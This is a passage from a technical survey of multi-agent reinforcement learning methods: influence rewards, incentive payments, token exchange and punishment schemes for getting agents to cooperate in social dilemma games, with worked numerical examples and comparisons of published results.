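Huang and colleagues then placed a single trained agent among three agents of another type and measured the trained agent's reward. Influence and A3C agents were both tested this way in 15 situations, and the influence agent earned less in 12 of them. The largest exception was in Snowdrift with partners that anticipate how others learn, where the influence agent scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the A3C agent scored 0.33. Because this test measures one agent's own reward, it is only indirect evidence about the collective return.

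The influence reward did somewhat better in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which also gave every baseline an action for punishing others. In its Coin Game, two agents each have their own colour. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but picking up a coin of the other agent's colour takes 2 points from that agent. Agents trained with the influence reward learned to leave some, but not all, of each other's coins alone. In Snowdrift they made progress but took longer to learn to clear the snow than agents using the new punishment method. In Stag-Hunt they again hunted hares.

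The influence reward also failed in Foraging, a game with 12 agents. Some of them can pick forbidden berries worth 4 points, but doing so permanently lowers the value of the other agents' berries from 3 points to 1. Neither the influence agents nor any of the other baselines learned to prevent this, so the failure is not specific to the influence reward.

These comparisons are also limited because the researchers were testing their own methods and had more reason to tune those than the baselines. They used different games, so their results do not contradict the scores in Cleanup and Harvest, but they do suggest that the benefit of rewarding influence depends on the game.

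Even results from games called Cleanup are often not comparable. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes a version in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shrinks the map to 8 by 8 cells, removes the beams, and makes agents walk to the waste to clean it. Scores from either version can't be compared with the learned-model agents' 392 points.

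### Whether influence produces coordination

Jaques and colleagues expect the influence reward to help because agents that coordinate usually affect one another. They call influence "arguably necessary" for coordination. Two agents carrying an object, for example, have to adjust to each other's movements.

Agents can coordinate without influencing each other. If one agent in Cleanup always cleans and another always collects apples, they coordinate, but their influence is zero because neither responds to the other. Agents need to influence each other when the right action depends on something only one of them knows, or when they haven't yet settled who does what. The influence reward may therefore help a group find a convention and then give the agents a reason to depart from it.

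Influence is also not sufficient to raise the collective return. Suppose that in Harvest agent k stands in a narrow passage half the time. Agent j heads for the passage with probability 0.9 when it is clear and 0.1 when k blocks it. These are the probabilities from the earlier worked example, so k earns 0.368 nats for blocking, the same as it would for a useful signal. Agent k can also gain influence through threats. If earlier fines of 50 have taught j to flee whenever k turns towards it, k can influence j just by turning. It loses the 1 point for firing the beam only when it has to reinforce this response.

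In Harvest, threats could even raise the collective return. The runs that Jaques and colleagues left out show that a group does well when one of its members collects nothing, and an influencer that drives another agent away from the apples would have a similar effect. The correction for inequality only partly guards against this. If four agents share the apples equally and the fifth gets none, G is 0.2, so excluding the fifth agent still raises the corrected score if it increases the collective return by more than a quarter. There is no evidence that the published scores came about this way, but ruling it out would require knowing how often the influencers blocked or chased others.

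Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) make a related objection in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. They conclude that the reward has limited use as an incentive to cooperate, because the KL divergence measures only how much another agent's behaviour changes. In Harvest, for example, k gets the same reward for driving off an agent that left some apples to regrow as for driving off one that stripped the patch, so the other agents don't learn that restraint benefits them. Zhou and colleagues instead reward an agent for benefiting agents that benefited it and harming those that harmed it.

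This objection fits the results in Stag-Hunt. An agent can change another's next move by joining it beside a stag or by taking the hare it was heading for, and the influence reward does not favour the stag. The successes in Cleanup and Harvest show that rewarding influence can still raise the collective return. Agents in those games also learned from the environment's reward, and useful signals may have been easier to learn than threats.

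### Whether influential messages help the listener

Jaques and colleagues argue that influential messages must help the listener, because the listener learns how to move only from the environment's reward. As evidence, they sampled 100 combinations of settings and random seeds in each game and found that how much agents were influenced correlated with how much reward they received, at 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

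Helpful messages could explain these correlations, but so could the mix of good and bad settings in the sample. Settings that make agents learn well could raise both their earnings and their responsiveness to symbols. A more direct test would be to replace the symbols with random ones after training and check whether the listeners earn less.

The argument does hold for a listener that best responds, meaning that it chooses whatever earns it the most given how the speaker uses the symbols. Such a listener can always ignore a symbol, so on average having the symbol can't make it worse off. Suppose a listener at the river in Cleanup has to decide whether to stay or go to the field. Staying is worth 1 point. Going is worth 3 if there are apples, which is the case half the time, and 0 if there are none. Without a message, going is worth 1.5 on average, so the listener goes. Now a speaker sends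 one of two symbols, "apples" or "no apples":

| Symbol is correct | What the listener does | Its average payoff | Influence of the symbol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | Always goes | 1.5 | 0 |
| 60% of the time | Always goes | 1.5 | 0 |
| 80% of the time | Follows the symbol | 1.7 | 0.693 |
| 100% of the time | Follows the symbol | 2.0 | 0.693 |

The listener starts to follow the symbol once it is correct more than two-thirds of the time. Below that accuracy, going is still worth more than 1 point even after "no apples". In this example, a symbol has influence only if it is useful, but the size of the influence is a poor measure of the benefit. The speaker earns the same 0.693 nats whether the symbol is correct 80% of the time or always, so the influence reward gives the speaker no reason to become more accurate.

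A listener that is still learning can be worse off. Suppose it has learned to follow a symbol that was always correct, and the speaker then starts choosing symbols at random. The listener earns 1.25 points on average, less than the 1.5 it would earn by ignoring the symbol, but the speaker's influence stays at 0.693 until the listener adapts. If the speaker swapped the two symbols instead, the listener would earn only 0.5. In the best Cleanup settings, the speaker's choice of symbol did not depend on the environment's reward, so it had nothing to gain from misleading the listener. In the best Harvest settings, the choice also depended on the apples the speaker collected, so the speaker could gain by sending a rival away from them.

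Repeated meetings limit this, because listeners learn to ignore an unreliable speaker. If the agents meet only once, the listener has to rely on what symbols usually mean across all speakers. If a fraction f of the speakers is always correct and the rest choose at random, a symbol is correct with probability (1 + f)/2. This probability exceeds two-thirds when f exceeds one-third, so almost two-thirds of the speakers could send random symbols and keep their full influence. Listeners would still gain on average, but they would lose in each meeting with one of those speakers.

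A message that helps the listener can still lower the collective return. Suppose a Harvest patch has one apple left, and ten empty spots are close enough to it for apples to regrow there. Each spot regrows with probability 0.005 per step, so if nobody takes the apple, about four will have regrown after 100 steps, and probably more, because regrowth speeds up as apples return. If a message leads the listener to take the apple, the listener gains 1 point and the group loses all future apples from that patch.

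Messages can also hurt the listeners themselves when several respond. The best-response argument holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. If four agents at the river learn from a symbol that apples have appeared, each gains by going to the field as long as the others keep cleaning. If all four go, the river fills with waste and the apples stop growing. Of their two games, Jaques and colleagues found the stronger correlation between being influenced and earning more in Cleanup, yet the message version had the lowest collective return of the three versions tested there.

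## Rewarding influence on states, discoveries and values

The social-influence reward measures only changes in another agent's next action. If one agent holds a door open for another that was already walking towards it, the first agent gets no influence reward, because the second agent's next action is the same either way. Other researchers have rewarded agents for changing where others end up, what they discover or how much reward they can expect.

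### Influence on another agent's state and return

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, studied tasks in which a team earns nothing until its members have completed a long joint effort. Each agent receives the team reward r and a curiosity reward u, which is larger the less often the agent has visited its current state. Curiosity alone makes each agent explore separately, so the agents may rarely reach the places where one can help another. Exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI) therefore also rewards agent k for its effect on agent j's next state, s_j′:

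r_k = r + u_k + β · ln( p(s_j′ | s_k, s_j, a_k, a_j) / p(s_j′ | s_j, a_j) )

The numerator is conditioned on both agents' states and actions. The denominator is conditioned only on j's own state and action, and averages over k's usual states and actions. If k makes no difference to j's next state, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. On average, the reward equals the mutual information between j's next state and k's state and action, given j's own state and action. Because j's action is held fixed, correlation between the two agents' actions is not enough to earn k a reward.

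EITI ignores whether the effect is useful, so opening a door to an empty room earns as much as opening one to the goal. Exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI) addresses this by including the value of j's new situation:

r_k = r + u_k + β · [ u_j + γ · (1 − p(s_j′ | s_j, a_j) / p(s_j′ | s_k, s_j, a_k, a_j)) · V_j(s′) ]

V_j(s′) is the return j can expect from the new state s′, including team reward and curiosity. The factor in front of it is zero if k made no difference and close to 1 if j would hardly ever have reached s′ without k.

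Suppose a door joins two rooms and is open only while agent k stands on a switch. Agent j is at the door and tries to walk right at every step, whether or not the door is open. So far, k has been on the switch in 10% of these steps. The value of j's current room is 2, and the table compares a far room worth 10 with one worth 0. Both β and γ are 1, and the table leaves out the curiosity rewards.

| Agent k | Agent j | Action influence | EITI | EDTI, far room worth 10 | EDTI, far room worth 0 |
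| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the switch | Goes through | 0 | ln(1/0.1) = 2.303 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Off the switch | Stays | 0 | ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |

Action influence gives no reward for pressing the switch, because j walks right whether or not it is pressed. EITI rewards pressing it regardless of what is behind the door, while EDTI rewards it only if the far room is worth reaching.

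Like action influence, both rewards are still higher for rare events. Once k is on the switch 90% of the time, pressing it earns only 0.105 under EITI and 1 under EDTI. This matters less for exploration, because by then the agents may have found the team reward and can learn from that.

### Tests with doors, boxes and beasts

Wang and colleagues used a similar task, called pass, in a 30-by-30 maze. Two agents start in one room and receive 1,000 points only when both have reached the other. Each room has a switch that opens the door between them, so one agent has to hold the door open for its partner, which then has to hold it open from the other side. Both EITI and EDTI agents learned this within 9,000 updates. Three of the comparison methods, including a single network that controlled both agents, also did, but more slowly. Agents rewarded for action influence and curiosity did not learn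 it.

A second task, secret-room, has three doors, only one of which leads to the goal. After 7,400 updates, EITI still rewarded the agents equally at all three doors, while EDTI concentrated its reward on the useful one. EDTI agents also performed better. On pass, where every switch is useful, EITI's reward settled sooner because it doesn't depend on learned values.

In push-box, two agents have to push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time. The baselines hardly earned anything, while EITI and EDTI agents quickly learned to move the box. In island, two agents can collect treasures worth 10 points each or attack a dangerous beast together for 300. EITI and EDTI agents quickly learned to catch the beast. Wang and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and present the results as learning curves.

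Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, give numerical scores for two of these tasks. They ran each method ten times for 20,000 updates, with these results (standard deviations in brackets):

| Task | EITI | EDTI | Action influence | Fayad and Ibrahim's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-box, team performance | 75 (79) | 136 (45) | 87 (66) | 147 (34) |
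| Secret-room, success rate | 46% (6) | 34% (2) | 25% (10) | 68% (4) |

EITI beat EDTI in secret-room here, but Wang and colleagues found the opposite in the task they had designed to show EDTI's advantage. In push-box, EITI did no better than action influence, though both scores varied a lot between runs. The advantage of each reward therefore seems to depend on the implementation as well as the task.

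Fayad and Ibrahim's own method rewards an agent for bringing its teammates' value estimates closer to their learning targets:

F_k = average over j of ( Q_j − y_j )²,  y_j = r_j + γ · Q_j,target

Here Q_j is j's estimated return from the current step, and y_j is the reward j received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Agent k tries to make F_k small. But a small gap between Q_j and y_j only means that j's estimate is accurate, and an agent that never receives a reward can predict its return perfectly. The method also includes a separate reward for varied team behaviour, so its lead in the table can't be credited to influence alone.

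### Situations where influence is possible

Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for being in situations where their choice of action would matter to others. The reward for agent k is

r_k = r + α · Σ_j I( s_j′ ; a_k | s_k )

where I is the mutual information between k's action and j's next state, given k's current state. To estimate it, the training program draws k's actions uniformly at random instead of using k's policy. This fixes the bias towards rare actions, because the result no longer depends on how often k takes each one.

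Suppose k stands beside the switch in the two-room example and has five possible moves, one of which takes it onto the switch. If each move is equally likely, j gets through one time in five, and the mutual information is 0.2 · ln 5 + 0.8 · ln 1.25 = 0.50 nats. The mutual information is zero if k is too far away to reach the switch in one move, so the reward encourages k to approach the switch. But k gets the same 0.50 nats whether it presses the switch or waits beside it, so it has to learn from the team reward which move to make. Empowerment is a similar measure, but it uses the action probabilities that maximize the mutual information instead of equal ones.

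Du and colleagues added the reward to MADDPG, a method in which agents train with shared information but act on their own observations. They compared it with plain MADDPG, action influence and PMIC, which encourages or discourages links between joint actions and states depending on whether those links help the team. The tasks were catching prey, reaching separate landmarks and spreading out along a line, with three to five agents. The new reward gave the best results in most cases, but its lead was small with four predators, and it only matched PMIC when three agents had to spread out along a line.

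Drawing actions at random seems to matter, because with five predators, performance fell when the program estimated influence from actions in past experience instead. In the same task, the best of the five weights α tested (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5) was 0.01.

### Shared rewards and mixed motives

In the tests on doors, boxes, prey and landmarks, all the agents receive the same team reward, so whatever helps one agent earn it helps the others too. The results show that influence rewards can help a team discover joint behaviour it would rarely find by chance, but not that an agent will help another at its own expense. Even the island task, which resembles a Stag Hunt, gives the points for each treasure to the whole team, so no agent gains by collecting treasures while its partner faces the beast.

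In a mixed-motive game, EITI could encourage obstruction. If the door is normally open and k shuts it one time in ten, shutting it earns k a reward of 2.303, the same as opening a closed door did. In a team task, obstructing j also reduces the team reward, which discourages k from doing it. But if j is a rival for apples in the next room, k may benefit from keeping j out, in addition to earning the influence reward.

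EDTI would instead reward k for its effect on j's return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, suppose A receives its own points plus β times the change it causes in B's points. If B cooperates, A gives up 2 points by cooperating and B gains 3. If B defects, A gives up 1 and B gains 4. Cooperation is therefore better for A in both cases once β exceeds 2/3. But this reward makes only A altruistic and gives a selfish B no reason to cooperate, so B can defect and earn 5 points a round while A earns none.

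### Rewarding peers for discoveries

Individual rewards feature in Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, where an agent earns more if its messages lead others to something new. The reward for k's messages is

c_k = Σ_j [ w₁ · PI_kj + w₂ · PI_kj · r_j + w₃ · VI_kj ]

PI_kj is the influence of k's message on j's policy, as in the message version of action influence. VI_kj is the change in j's expected return when j receives k's actual message instead of an average one. The reward r_j can include j's environment reward and its curiosity reward, which is high when j sees something unfamiliar. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts.

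The product PI · r_j is the new part. In the best version, r_j was j's curiosity reward alone and PI was the pointwise mutual information, which is negative if j does something that the message made less likely. Suppose k's message raises j's probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.9, and one of the two directions leads to a discovery that gives j a curiosity reward of 2. If the discovery is on the left, k's expected reward is 0.9 × 0.588 × 2 = 1.06. If it is on the right, k's expected reward is 0.1 × (−1.609) × 2 = −0.32. Rewarding action influence would give k 0.368 in both cases. The product still has a flaw, because if both directions lead to equally good discoveries, k's expected reward is 0.74 even though its message gains j nothing.

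Kölle and colleagues tested each term separately in a game called Consume/Explore. Each of the four agents has a production line that initially delivers one item every ten steps. Consuming an item earns the agent 1 point. Exploring earns nothing immediately, but every 2,000 successful explorations raise production for all four agents by one item, up to five. Exploration is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at the same time. The baselines were plain PPO and PPO with curiosity, and each method had three training runs and 600 test episodes.

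Plain PPO got worse during training. Adding curiosity helped, and each of the three influence terms raised the collective return further. The product term gave the highest and most consistent return, though agents rewarded for action influence explored more. With the product term, two agents did most of the exploring while the other two mostly consumed. The baselines appear to have had no message channel, so some of the gain may come from communication itself.

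Kölle and colleagues call the game a sequential social dilemma, but the conflict of interests looks weak at the settings they used. An agent with one item every ten steps needs only one of those steps to consume it, and even at full production it needs only half its steps. It can explore during the other steps without giving up any items, and failed exploration carries no penalty. The result is therefore better evidence that the reward helps agents discover a delayed benefit than that it makes selfish agents cooperate. Zhou and colleagues also use a change in expected return, similar to VI, but to reward reciprocity.

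### Measures for analysis only

Researchers also measure influence to understand agents without using it as a reward. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examine trained agents using only their policies. They define *instrumental empowerment* as the largest mutual information that one agent could create between its own action and another's next action. In practice, they measure whether an action makes the others more certain what to do:

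C_j = ln |A_j| − H(a_j | s)

|A_j| is the number of actions available to j, and H is the entropy of j's policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The program applies the agents' simultaneous moves one at a time and records how much k's move changes C_j for agents that have not yet moved. It then averages these changes over time and over different orders of play, following the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players.

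In an example from Selmonaj and colleagues, agent k steps on a key that opens a shortcut to agent j's target. Agent j then has more possible moves but is more certain which one to take. If the key opened useless paths instead, j would have more options but be no better off. An agent's certainty can therefore be a better sign of help than its number of options. But if j switches from being 90% likely to go left to 90% likely to go right, its certainty, C_j, doesn't change, so they also measure how similar the agents' policies are.

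Selmonaj and colleagues checked whether agents' certainty about what to do rises with their learned value estimates. It mostly did in 500 episodes of a foraging game where three agents have to collect an apple together. In 500 episodes of a mixed-motive game of tag, an approaching predator made its prey more certain what to do but lowered the prey's expected return. Rewarding agents for making others more certain could therefore encourage one agent to threaten another into fleeing. In simulated football, certainty and value did not always match within the single episode they plotted, but changes in certainty again correlated with changes in value in averages over 50 episodes.

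Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure called Level of Influence to decide where training with varied partners is worth the cost. It measures how much one agent's reward R depends on which policy θ its partner has, given its own policy φ:

LoI = I(R; θ | φ) = Σ_φ P(φ) Σ_θ P(θ) · KL( p(R | θ, φ) ‖ p(R | φ) )

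A Level of Influence of zero means that the partner's policy makes no difference to the agent's reward. Chen and colleagues calculated the level for four two-player games on four maps each. They also compared agents trained against copies of themselves with agents trained in populations of three or five, pairing them all with the same unfamiliar partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the medium-sized map had the highest level, 1.385, and training in a population of three raised the agent's average reward there from 64.6 to 84.2. On a map with obstacles, the level was 1.100 and the reward rose only from 45.1 to 49.2.

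The correlation between Level of Influence and the benefit of larger populations was 0.99 in Chicken, 0.94 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.87 in Stag Hunt and 0.86 in a pure coordination game. With four maps per game, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the one for Chicken does.

Chen and colleagues tested the measure by dividing 120 million training steps among the maps, giving more to those with a higher Level of Influence. Agents earned significantly more than with an equal split in three of the games, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Calculating the levels took another 30 million steps, though an estimate using only 10 million gave similar results. Even in the mixed-motive games, the scores measure how well one agent does with unfamiliar partners, so they don't show whether the pair's collective return rose.

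## Shaping others through rewards, punishment and reciprocity

An influence reward goes to the agent that exerts the influence. An agent can also change what others learn by changing the rewards they get for their actions. It can do this by giving them rewards or penalties, or by treating them as they have treated it.

### What a payment has to achieve

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose agents A and B each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Now suppose A also gives B a reward of x whenever B cooperates. If A cooperates, B earns 3 + x by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so B does better to cooperate when x exceeds 2. If A defects, B earns x by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so x only has to exceed 1.

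The same thresholds apply to a naive learner. Without payments, the slope of B's expected payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −(1 + p), where p is A's probability of cooperating. The payment changes the slope to x − 1 − p, so B learns to cooperate if x is greater than 1 + p.

Who gains depends on who pays and on what the payer does:

| Arrangement | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum |
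| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No payments, both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A pays 2.1, both cooperate | 0.9 | 5.1 | 6 |
| A pays 1.1 and defects, B cooperates | 3.9 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Each pays the other 2.1, both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If only A pays and both cooperate, A ends up slightly worse off than under mutual defection. A does much better by defecting and paying B 1.1 points, which leaves B barely better off than before. If both pay, the payments cancel out and each keeps 3 points.

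A fine for defecting has to exceed the same thresholds. The fine costs nothing once B always cooperates, whereas a payment has to continue. But each fine lowers the group's total, while a payment only moves points from one agent to another. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) separates the cost to the agent that rewards or punishes from the effect on its target. A reward raises the total if the effect exceeds the cost. A punishment always lowers the total by the sum of the cost and the effect.

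Transferring reward between agents can also help in games like Stag Hunt, where an agent gains nothing by defecting on a cooperator but does badly if it cooperates alone. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let agents give away part of their own reward. Agents that could do this reached the better outcome more often in risky coordination games.

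### Learning to Incentivize Others

An agent could treat rewarding another agent as one more action and learn by trial and error when to use it. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains why this is difficult. The recipient's behaviour changes only after many updates, usually in later episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return within one episode, so the giver may get no sign that its reward worked.

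Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), adds an *incentive function* to each agent. This is a network, separate from the policy, that takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a reward for each of the others. The reward lies between 0 and a maximum of 2 or 3, so an agent can pay others but not fine them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and each recipient j adds the incentives it receives to its reward from the environment.
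2. Each recipient updates its policy with an ordinary policy gradient.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver i adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environment return in the new episode, minus a weight α times the incentives it gave in the old one.

The recipient's update is

θ̂_j = θ_j + β · Σ_t ∇ log π_j(a_t | o_t) · G_t(η_i)

where β is the step size and o_t is j's observation. G_t is j's return from step t onwards, which depends on the parameters η_i of i's incentive function because it includes i's payments. Leaving out the cost, the giver's gradient is

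∇_η J_i = Σ_j (∇_η θ̂_j)ᵀ · ∇_θ̂ J_i

The first factor is how a change in i's incentives would have altered j's update. The second is how a change in j's policy affects i's return. The program can compute both because it has the formula for j's update and can differentiate through it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B's update changes its probability of cooperating, q, by β(x − 1 − p). Each unit of q increases A's return by 4 − p, so each unit of x increases A's next return by β(4 − p). Because this increase is always positive, A keeps raising the payment until B learns to cooperate. For their version of the game, Yang and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

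The proof ignores the cost of paying. With a cost weight of α, each unit of x costs A αq. If β is 0.01 and both agents cooperate half the time, the benefit is 0.035 and the cost is 0.5α, so A cuts its payment unless α is below 0.07. But A counts the benefit of only one update, though B's change in behaviour may last much longer.

Yang and colleagues found that their method was sensitive to α. If α was too large, incentives fell to zero before they could have any effect. They set it to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup, so the giver faced no penalty or almost none for giving incentives. In a third game, Escape Room, they set it to 1 but used a lower learning rate for the penalty. Incentives do not reduce the reward from which the giver's policy learns in any of the games, whereas Kong and colleagues subtract gifts from the giver's own reward.

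### What the paid agents gained

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents came close to mutual cooperation in 20 runs. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy gradient learner, the learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected, as in the example where A gives a reward of 1.1. Their collective return was about −3 a round, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection.

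In Escape Room, an agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever. Each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. LIO agents approached the best possible collective return, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. Ordinary learners had negative returns, and learners with an action for giving reward to others succeeded only in some runs.

In a version of the game where only one agent could use the door, a LIO agent also got an ordinary learner to pull the lever. But the learner's average reward was below zero even with the incentives, so it ended up worse off than if it had stayed where it was and received zero. Yang and colleagues explain that early incentives had made it likely to pull the lever, and that as it explored less, it kept doing so even when the incentives no longer made up for what it lost by pulling.

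In further tests with pairs of agents on small Cleanup maps, with five runs per method, LIO agents collected significantly more apples than actor-critic or inequity-averse agents and came close to a central controller trained on the joint reward. One agent cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

At several checkpoints up to episode 35,000, the collector's incentive function rewarded successful cleaning considerably more than firing the cleaning beam and missing. After episode 40,000, it rewarded misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the function stopped distinguishing between the two because the collector's partner no longer missed. A partner that then began to miss on purpose could have received rewards without cleaning anything.

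In the main version of LIO, the giver must know the recipient's policy parameters and update rule. In a decentralised version, the giver estimates the recipient's policy from its actions and simulates its update. This version solved Escape Room more slowly, and the giver still had to know the recipient's observations, its rewards and how it learns. LIO also requires a channel for sending rewards, and recipients can't refuse them. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using incentives to exploit others.

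### Exchanged tokens

Agents can also exchange rewards by a fixed rule instead of learning what rewards to give. Thomy Phan and colleagues introduced one such rule, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in 2022. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes an exchange in which an agent that is doing at least as well as expected sends its neighbours a token of value x. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward. If it is then doing at least as well as expected, it replies with a token of value x, and otherwise with one of −x.

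*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) calculates how tokens of value x change the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used here, agents receive 3 + 2x each if both cooperate and still receive 1 each if both defect. An agent that defects on a cooperator receives 5 − x, and the cooperator receives x. Cooperation is therefore better against either move if x exceeds 1. Multiplying all the game's payoffs by ten would leave the dilemma the same, but x would then have to exceed 10. *MEDIATE* (2024) also describes having to set the token's value in advance as a central limitation of MATE.

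*Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) lets the token value vary. In its method, SI-MATE, agents share how much better or worse each step turned out than they expected. If the total of these differences for an agent and its neighbours has risen since the last step, and the agent has just earned a reward, the agent sends tokens equal to the rise. If the total has fallen, the agent penalises itself by α times the fall, with α = 2 in the experiments.

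Suppose an agent in the Coin Game picks up another agent's coin, which earns it 1 point and takes 2 points from the other. If nothing happened in the previous step and no one's expectations have changed, the total falls by 1. The agent then penalises itself by 2 points and is left with −1. If it picks up its own coin instead, the total rises by 1, and it sends a token worth 1 to each neighbour.

Mizuno and colleagues ran each method five times in a four-agent Coin Game. SI-MATE achieved a collective return 50% higher than MATE with a token value of 1, and slightly higher than MATE with a hand-tuned value of 1.5. Without the self-penalty, SI-MATE agents did not learn to cooperate. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from agents penalising themselves, which a selfish agent would have no reason to do.

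Altmann and colleagues replace the token with a difference in rewards. In their method, DRIVE, an agent that is doing at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbours make the opposite adjustment to theirs.

If A keeps defecting while B cooperates, A reports 5, and B, whose average is 0, replies with −5. The adjustment leaves A with 0 and B with 5, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. This remains true if all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. But the penalty is much weaker for an occasional defection. If B's average is still close to 3, B replies with about −2 and A keeps about 3 points, almost exactly what it would have earned by cooperating.

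Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times. With fixed rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the Coin Game and Harvest. When the reward scale changed during training, DRIVE agents kept cooperating apart from brief dips. MATE agents cooperated much less in all but one case, sometimes less than naive learners. LIO agents kept cooperating in the four-agent Coin Game but not elsewhere.

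These protocols depend on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply can impose an undeserved penalty, because DRIVE uses the lowest reply. They argue that an agent gains no lasting advantage by staying out of the exchange, since it loses the benefits of reciprocity. But in the two-player example, a defector that neither reports nor replies keeps its 5 points.

### Punishment between learners

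Everyone benefits if punishment deters defection, but punishing reduces the punisher's own reward, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others. This is the *second-order free-rider problem*. Punished agents may also retaliate, and agents may punish cooperators instead of defectors.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, studied direct punishment in populations of five Q-learning agents. After each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents could punish another agent. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 or 12 points, depending on the experiment, for a net loss of 3 or a net gain of 2. In some populations, agents also used reputations to choose their partners.

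Direct punishment, in which agents punish their own partners, increased cooperation over 20 repetitions. Punishment by uninvolved agents increased it more, and combining the two increased it most. But populations with direct punishment alone had the highest total reward. Agents could also tell whom to punish from the compensation, so they didn't have to work out for themselves what counts as defection.

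In the adaptive punishment method of Tang and colleagues, agents have to work out which actions are defections. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce the first agent's reward. An action counts as a defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely, and the fine increases with that probability. The chance of punishing a defection is 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defections. If it failed in four out of ten periods, for example, the chance is 60%.

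Tang and colleagues analyse a game in which five agents can each contribute 1 point to a pool, which is tripled and divided equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its point, losing 0.4. If the other four agents each fine a defector δ, contributing is better when the total fine, 4δ, exceeds 0.4, which means δ must exceed 0.1. In their experiments, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only if the cost of punishing was 0.4 or less. A fine of 0.3 was enough at every cost tested, up to 1.4.

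They then removed parts of the method in four other games. The scores are collective returns from the environment and leave out the fines and the cost of punishing:

| Version | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag-Hunt | Foraging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained defection predictor | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
| Always punishes defections | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

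Recognising defection is essential. Adapting the chance of punishment, however, made almost no difference when agents trained with copies of themselves, because they soon stopped defecting and left little to punish. It did help against opponents programmed to defect regardless, by saving the punisher the cost of useless fines.

The method avoids the second-order free-rider problem by design, because agents follow the punishment rule and can't learn to leave punishing to others. Each agent judges defection by its own interests. In the Coin Game, an agent might treat a rival as a defector for picking up a coin of the rival's own colour, because the agent wanted that coin. This did not prevent cooperation in the games tested.

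Punishment can fail to increase cooperation even without retaliation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had language models play a game in which players contribute to a common pool. Allowing costly punishment slightly reduced contributions, and models that contributed more received more punishment. Being punished in one round was almost uncorrelated with punishing others in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12). Retaliation may explain why people punish cooperators, but it doesn't fit these models' behaviour.

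### Reciprocity through ordinary actions

Zhou and colleagues need neither a channel for rewards nor access to another agent's learning rule. Their agents, called *Reciprocators*, reward and punish others through the actions already available in the game. A Reciprocator k first estimates the *value influence* of another agent i, which is how much i's action changed k's expected return:

VI_i→k = Q_k(s, a) − Σ_ã π_i(ã) · Q_k(s, a with ã in place of a_i)

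Here Q_k is k's expected return given the state s and all the agents' actions a, and π_i(ã) is i's probability of taking action ã. The sum is k's expected return averaged over the actions i might take. Unlike the social-influence reward, value influence is negative when i's action harms k.

The Reciprocator keeps a running balance of what i has done to it minus what it has done to i:

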